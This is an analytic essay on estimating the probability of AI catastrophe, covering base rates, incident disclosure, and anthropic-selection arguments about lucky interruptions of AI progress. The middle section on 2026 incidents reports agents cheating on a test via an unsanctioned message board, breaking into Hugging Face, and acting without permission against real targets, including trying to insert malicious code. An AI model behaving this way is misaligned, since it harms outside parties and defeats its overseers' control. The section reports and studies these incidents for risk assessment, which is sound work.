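Forecasters still use base rates heavily for older dangers. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counted four large natural pandemics in the last hundred years, which implies a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next ten years. Its members all adjusted downwards from this, giving estimates between 10% and 30% and a combined figure of 22%. The base rate depends on the window, and extending it by a few years to include the Spanish flu would raise the rate to about 38%.

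*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year, or about one event in five centuries. Such an event leaves most people alive to record it, so Q is 1 and observation selection has no effect on the count.

At 0.2% a year, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is about 14%. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert, assuming rapid progress in AI, gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of roughly that size from any cause and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. Either these experts think the other dangers have become much smaller, or they did not start from the historical rate. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

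Forecasts for AI itself rely much more on judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the lack of historical data as one reason AI scenarios are so hard to quantify. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks each scenario into how often someone starts a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the resulting harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe this method as using historical data for a baseline, then having experts estimate how much AI adds to it.

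A baseline without AI works reasonably well for cyberattacks, which people carried out for decades before they had AI. But Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report the concern that it will become harder to know how often attacks would succeed without AI as attackers adopt it in ways outsiders can't see. There has never been such a baseline for an AI takeover.

Some recent work adopts another group's judgement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of international agreements to slow AI down, uses a 75% probability of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, and 40% if governments cap the risk that each company may take. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper presents them as illustrative and also tries 25% in place of 75%. A correction for the anthropic shadow does not apply to such a forecast,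 because the forecast does not use a historical frequency.

### No AI catastrophe so far

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so widely used, fairly capable AI systems have been around for about four years, and none has caused a catastrophe. If the yearly risk of catastrophe had been a constant p, the probability of getting through four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴.

| Yearly risk | Probability of no catastrophe in four years |
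|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 50%, but hardly anybody believed the risk was that high. It favours 1% over 10% by only about 1.5 to 1, and it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 1%. The forecaster who lowered her estimate from 17% to 5% because of a clean record needed evidence that favoured the lower risk by 4 to 1. A clean record would have to last about 15 years to favour 1% over 10% that strongly.

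This also limits how much an anthropic shadow could change the estimate. If an AI catastrophe would leave no survivors and Thomas is wrong, the years without a catastrophe are not evidence about the risk. Ignoring them would raise the odds of a 10% yearly risk, relative to a 1% yearly risk, by a factor of 1.5.

Even this weak evidence depends on the assumption that risk is constant, but AI systems have changed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a forecast of the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Risk may not grow at the same pace as ability, but suppose it doubles every year. If the risk next year is 10%, the risks in the last four years were about 0.6%, 1.25%,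 2.5% and 5%, and the probability of getting through all four was 91%. If the risk next year is 1%, that probability was 99%. Under this assumption, four years without a catastrophe favour the lower risk by only 1.1 to 1.

On some theories, the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is no evidence about how dangerous later systems will be. If AI can cause a catastrophe only once it can outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, and no system has yet been able to, then the past four years were certain to pass without one. This follows from the limits of those systems and doesn't depend on an observation selection effect.

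### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to find out how the test was scored, and they seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

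The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own tests the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise run 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but thought that several cases had come close to causing it. In October AISI published a follow-up on why the model had behaved this way.

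These were near misses only in a loose sense. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of losing control of an AI. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as when humanity dies out. The AISI incident looks like a deviation, and the Hugging Face break-in probably was one too. Even if the reviewer had accepted the malicious code, much more would have had to go wrong to cause anything like an AI catastrophe.

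Nobody's existence depended on how either incident ended, so Q and the overconfidence factor of Ćirković and colleagues both equal 1. Even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow would not need to correct for it in these two cases.

The method that gave about 1.2% a year for nuclear war doesn't help much for AI catastrophe. The nuclear estimate depended mostly on 80 years of data. With only four years of data, the same flat priors give a yearly risk of 12.5% with no incidents and about 19% with two, and nearly all of that risk comes from the priors.

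Forecasters can make better use of the incidents by asking which step toward catastrophe they are evidence about. Suppose a forecaster reached an estimate of 10% by assigning a 50% chance that capable agents will often ignore the limits people set them and a 20% chance that, if they do, the result is a catastrophe. After July 2026 she might raise the first probability to 95%, which would bring her estimate to 19%. The incidents provide little evidence about the second probability, because nobody found out whether such agents could resist a determined effort to stop them. People might also respond to the incidents in ways that lower the second probability. Some of the forecasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed 10% of humanity. If the response halved her second probability, her estimate would fall back to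 9.5%.

### Disclosure, tests and the choice of forecasters

Forecasters can count only the incidents that they hear about. If companies disclose a share d of their serious incidents, then

true rate = reported rate / d

If companies disclose one in five incidents, the true rate is five times the reported rate. Ćirković and colleagues' correction for rare events has the same form, but divides by the probability of surviving the event instead of the fraction disclosed. Our survival is also evidence that such events are rare, which cancels their correction. People who read incident reports would exist whether or not companies published anything, so their existence is no evidence that incidents are rare, and the correction for disclosure is needed in full.

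Nobody knows d. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. The break-in at Hugging Face was hard to keep quiet because it had an outside victim. Greenblatt reports that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during OpenAI's training runs since May, which outsiders could learn only from OpenAI. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded from the investigation how well its safeguards had worked and how far the breach had gone. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post about the findings, wanted neutral investigators to be given, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the American transport safety board has after a crash.

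*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation has better records than AI because people notice when an aircraft crashes, so regulators can compare such a target with experience. An AI agent's misconduct is easier to miss. General monitoring alerted AISI's security team to unusual data leaving its systems, but nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

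Better disclosure will make trends in reported incidents harder to interpret. Stix and colleagues note that a California law, Senate Bill 53, counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. If ten incidents happen every year and the share disclosed rises from one in five to all, the reported number rises from two to ten even though nothing has become more dangerous. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that developers publicise successes more than failures, and that it is often unclear whether an AI or a person was responsible for an incident.

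The AI Incident Database has over 1,000 cases, from car crashes to biased hiring, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which deals with insurance for AI agents, uses outside loss records to judge how large losses can be but deliberately does not infer from them how often losses happen. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the yearly probability of an incident that kills everyone by extrapolating from deaths in the AI Incident Database. The result was zero if he assumed a normal distribution and up to 0.01% if he assumed one with a heavier tail. None of the distributions fitted the data, and he recommends great scepticism about the results.

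His work with the database also shows that the estimated probability of an incident depends heavily on what you count as one trial. About 0.03% of AI companies founded since 1982 had a reported "critical" incident, a category that includes serious disruption at a national scale. If the histories of all those companies ran again, with a 0.03% chance for each, the probability of at least one critical incident would be 99.3%.

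The incidents people find also depend on which tests they run. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models examined. Three months later, AISI found agents targeting real people in an exercise meant to measure hacking ability. It had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards, and a mistake in some runs made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Based on AISI's figures, Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These are not base rates for ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

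The choice of forecasters can matter more than any of this. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mainly people with excellent records in general forecasting, gave 0.12%. A panel with one concerned member for every nine skeptics would average about 2%, and the reverse mix would average about 18%.

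The two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed widely on the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, for which neither had a base rate. For a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 70% from top general forecasters, 62% from experts and 35% from the public, so neither the general forecasters nor the experts are simply more pessimistic about AI.

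## Whether selection makes lucky interruptions of AI progress likely

Suppose that building superhuman AI nearly always ends in catastrophe. Then most worlds that still have people in them a century from now will be ones where something interrupted AI development, such as a war that destroyed the chip factories. The blogger Karlin builds on this idea in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (LessWrong, May 2025). He thinks that if AI is as dangerous as the pessimists believe, we should take seriously the possibility of a disaster by the early 2030s that falls short of extinction but sets AI back by years or decades.

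He assumes that superhuman AI is close, dangerous by nature and hard to make safe. He also assumes that worlds which survive its arrival will hold countless conscious beings who remember our time or simulate it, and that worlds which don't survive will hold none. Finally, he assumes the strong self-sampling assumption, a version of SSA that treats your present moment of experience, instead of your whole life, as a random draw from a reference class. Most moments that seem to take place in the 2020s would then belong to worlds that survive, and those worlds probably needed luck to do so.

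Karlin calls the setback a "Rollback". It might be a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, or a bioterrorist attack that people blame on AI, leading to a worldwide taboo on it. He guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by about five years, assuming AI is not yet doing much to speed up its own development, and that a nuclear war would delay it by several decades. He admits that his sampling rule may be false, and that waiting may be more dangerous than hurrying, in which case most survivors would have hurried.

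In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin had already used a war over Taiwan as an example of what they call a "future anthropic shadow". They start from the idea that if the world constantly splits into branches, you will always find yourself in a branch where you are still alive.

### The collider that kept failing

People have argued about lucky interruptions before. In September 2008, physicists at CERN sent the first beams through the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which a few people feared might destroy the Earth. According to MIT News, a failed connection between two magnets caused an explosion that autumn and delayed the project by a year. Some commenters online said this was to be expected, because if the machine had worked, nobody would be here to discuss it.

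Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked readers whether it would take 10, 20 or 50 failures before they considered that explanation. He did not think the collider was dangerous. The exercise was a way to estimate how small a probability you give something by imagining how much evidence would change your mind.

A commenter called Davis started with odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly, and assumed that a harmless collider fails one time in five. If the collider is deadly, all surviving observers will see a failure, so he gave failure a probability of almost 1 in that case. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by five, and thirteen failures make them about even. Anders Sandberg, who also allowed for foul play, said he would start to believe in the danger after about thirty failures.

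Another commenter, simon, replied that failures are no evidence of danger, because a deadly collider is as likely to break down as a harmless one.

| | Deadly collider | Harmless collider |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collider fails, people survive | 200 | 200 |
| Collider works, people survive | 0 | 800 |
| Collider works, everyone dies | 800 | 0 |

Somebody who sees a failure is equally likely to be in a world where the collider is deadly or one where it is harmless. Davis correctly said that survivors of a deadly collider are five times as likely to have seen a failure, but he left out that people are also five times as likely to survive if the collider is harmless. These two effects cancel, as they do in Thomas's example of Jack and the volcano.

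Yudkowsky's own method assumed survival. He described it as self-sampling (SSA) without self-indication (SIA), and said he knew it was wrong but had nothing better. Robin Hanson agreed with simon and took the result as further support for SIA, although SSA usually gives a similar answer in such cases.

A long run of failures would still be evidence that something was causing them. One reader thought a secret group of saboteurs was a likelier explanation than a deadly collider. Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008), in *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal*, suggested a much stranger cause, a law of physics by which the future influences the past and prevents machines from making large numbers of Higgs particles. As weak evidence, they pointed out that the American Congress had cancelled an even more powerful collider after a quarter of its tunnel was built. They proposed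 a test in which CERN would draw a card, with perhaps a one in ten million chance of having to close the LHC. If such a law existed, it would make breakdowns more common in these machines, so breakdowns would be evidence for it regardless of who was left to observe them. Nielsen and Ninomiya called their own model "extremely unlikely to be true", and the LHC went on to run for years.

Yudkowsky also asked whether, after a hundred failures, you would keep the collider ready and fire it only after a nuclear terrorist attack or an economic crash, so that the only people left would be those whose world had escaped the disaster. The commenter Yvain imagined ten worlds, one of which suffers an attack. Firing the collider there kills everybody in that world and does nothing for the other nine, which were never going to be attacked. Selection only changes who is around afterwards, so it can't prevent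 an attack or start a war over Taiwan.

Turchin also applies his idea of anthropic fragility to colliders, and suggests that their experiments might set off an overdue catastrophe if they create conditions that never occur in nature. Karlin predicts a rescue, whereas Turchin is warning about human actions, and his warning doesn't make an interruption of AI progress more likely.

### Looking back and looking forward

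Suppose there is a 5% chance that something interrupts AI progress, that an interruption always saves humanity, and that without one the chance of doom is 99%. Out of 10,000 worlds like ours, 500 are interrupted and survive. Of the other 9,500, 95 survive. In 84% of the 595 surviving worlds, people look back on an interruption.

Today, people are alive in all 10,000 worlds, and nobody knows which one they are in. Only 500 of the worlds have an interruption ahead of them, so a forecaster should put the chance of an interruption at 5%. The survivors' estimate of 84% is also correct, but they know that they survived, and she doesn't yet know whether she will.

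A commenter on *Quantum Immortality* illustrates this with a trader who asks a genie whether he will become immortal. If the genie says yes, the trader has a reason to bet on a war over Taiwan that would interrupt AI progress. The commenter adds that believing in quantum immortality has the same effect as hearing the genie say yes. But even if every branch is real, it only follows that somebody like you survives in some of them. AI progress still continues without interruption in 95% of the branches that start from today.

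The 84% figure depends heavily on how many interrupted worlds survive. If an interruption only delays the danger, and just one interrupted world in ten survives, the figure drops to 34%. Karlin gives reasons to fear this, since he expects a great war to leave behind dark, conspiratorial politics and possibly centuries of stagnation.

The argument also depends on being sure that AI is so dangerous. In a puzzle that Miller and Turchin discuss, you guess the tenth digit of π before going to sleep, and seven coins are tossed in the night. You die unless your guess was right or all seven coins landed heads. You have a 10% chance of guessing correctly, but only a 1 in 128 chance of seven heads. If you wake up, you should be about 93% sure that you guessed correctly, because that was the more likely way to survive.

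If we survive AI, a more likely explanation than a lucky interruption may be that AI was never so dangerous. Suppose the forecaster gives equal odds to a 99% and a 10% chance of doom without an interruption. About 4,800 of the 10,000 worlds now survive, and only 10% of those had an interruption. One of Yudkowsky's commenters made a similar point about the collider. He said that if selection worked as people were suggesting, we should expect to live in a world that was never inclined to build the machine, rather than one that built it and then had a string of freak accidents.

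### What the rules for observers give

The prediction still fails under SIA or SSA unless we add an assumption about the future. The table uses the first version of the example, in which the chance of doom is 99% if nothing interrupts AI. In the table, we assume that every world has the same number of people at our stage and, for SSA, that only one of the possible worlds is real. In the fourth row, a surviving world eventually has a thousand times as many people as a doomed one.

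| Rule | Interruption | Doom |
|---|---|---|
| None, just the stated chances | 5% | 94% |
| SIA | 5% | 94% |
| SSA, reference class of people at our stage | 5% | 94% |
| SSA, reference class that includes future people | 0.005% | Over 99.9% |
| SIA, if each surviving world re-creates our time 1,000 times | 83% | 1.6% |

SIA changes nothing in the second row because each possible world has the same number of people in our situation. Including future people under SSA makes a lucky interruption less likely, because an interruption that saves humanity gives it a long future, and under the Doomsday argument a long future is less probable.

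Karlin can't avoid this by supposing that all the worlds are real. A moment of experience drawn at random from all of them would almost certainly come from a world that survives, but it would also almost certainly come from that world's distant future. Once you take into account that you seem to be living in the 2020s, the long futures no longer matter, and the probability of an interruption is 5% again.

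Turchin saw a related difficulty in Karlin's essay and commented that a five-year delay would not be enough. He thought a war would have to hold civilisation at about our level for a thousand years, so that the people living after it heavily outnumbered those before it. Even that wouldn't help, because those people would not be in our situation. They would know that the war had happened, and we know that it hasn't.

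### If our time is re-created

Only the last row of the table supports Karlin's conclusion. If surviving worlds produce a thousand re-creations of our time, and the people in them can't tell that they are in one, nearly everyone who seems to live in the 2020s belongs to a surviving world. Under SIA, the forecaster should then think almost as the survivors do. The same follows from Karlin's own rule if all the worlds exist. If only one of them is real, re-creations have much less effect under SSA, because they add to the reference class as well as to the number of people in our apparent situation.

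The premise that makes an interruption likely also makes doom unlikely. In the example, the probability of doom falls from 94% to 1.6%, so anyone who uses this argument to predict a war should also be less afraid of AI than before. Karlin accepts this and calls the idea "immensely hopeful". He says that no bunker would protect you from a hostile superintelligence, but that we seem to avoid that outcome.

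The re-creations help even less if the forecaster is unsure how dangerous AI is. If she starts with equal confidence in a 99% and a 10% chance of doom, she ends up with about a 10% chance of an interruption and a 0.1% chance of doom. She mainly concludes that AI was probably fairly safe all along.

The result also depends on which histories the survivors re-create. Karlin assumes that they remember or simulate their own. But they might be more interested in what could have happened, and also simulate histories that end in disaster. If they simulated a fair sample of the possible histories, only 5% of the simulations would contain an interruption. A simulated person also faces the risk that somebody will end the simulation early, as in the simulation reply to the SIA filter argument.

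Karlin already sees possible signs of the effect in the spread of wars since 2022 and in the odd chain of events that put the world's most important chip factories on an island that China claims. He compares our position to living in a fantasy novel where prophecy is real. A reader called Ape in the coat replied that this is belief in magic under a new name, and that a theory with such consequences is probably wrong. Under Simon's test for the collider, tension over Taiwan would be evidence for Karlin's view only if that view made it more likely, which it does not without the re-creations.

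Karlin also gives reasons to expect a war that don't depend on any theory of observers. He puts the chance of one between the United States and China by 2050 at 10% to 50% before considering AI, and argues that a country losing the race to build superhuman AI would be tempted by sabotage or worse. A forecaster who finds this convincing can raise her estimate of an interruption. Raising it from 5% to 10% in the original example lowers her estimate of doom from 94% to 89%.
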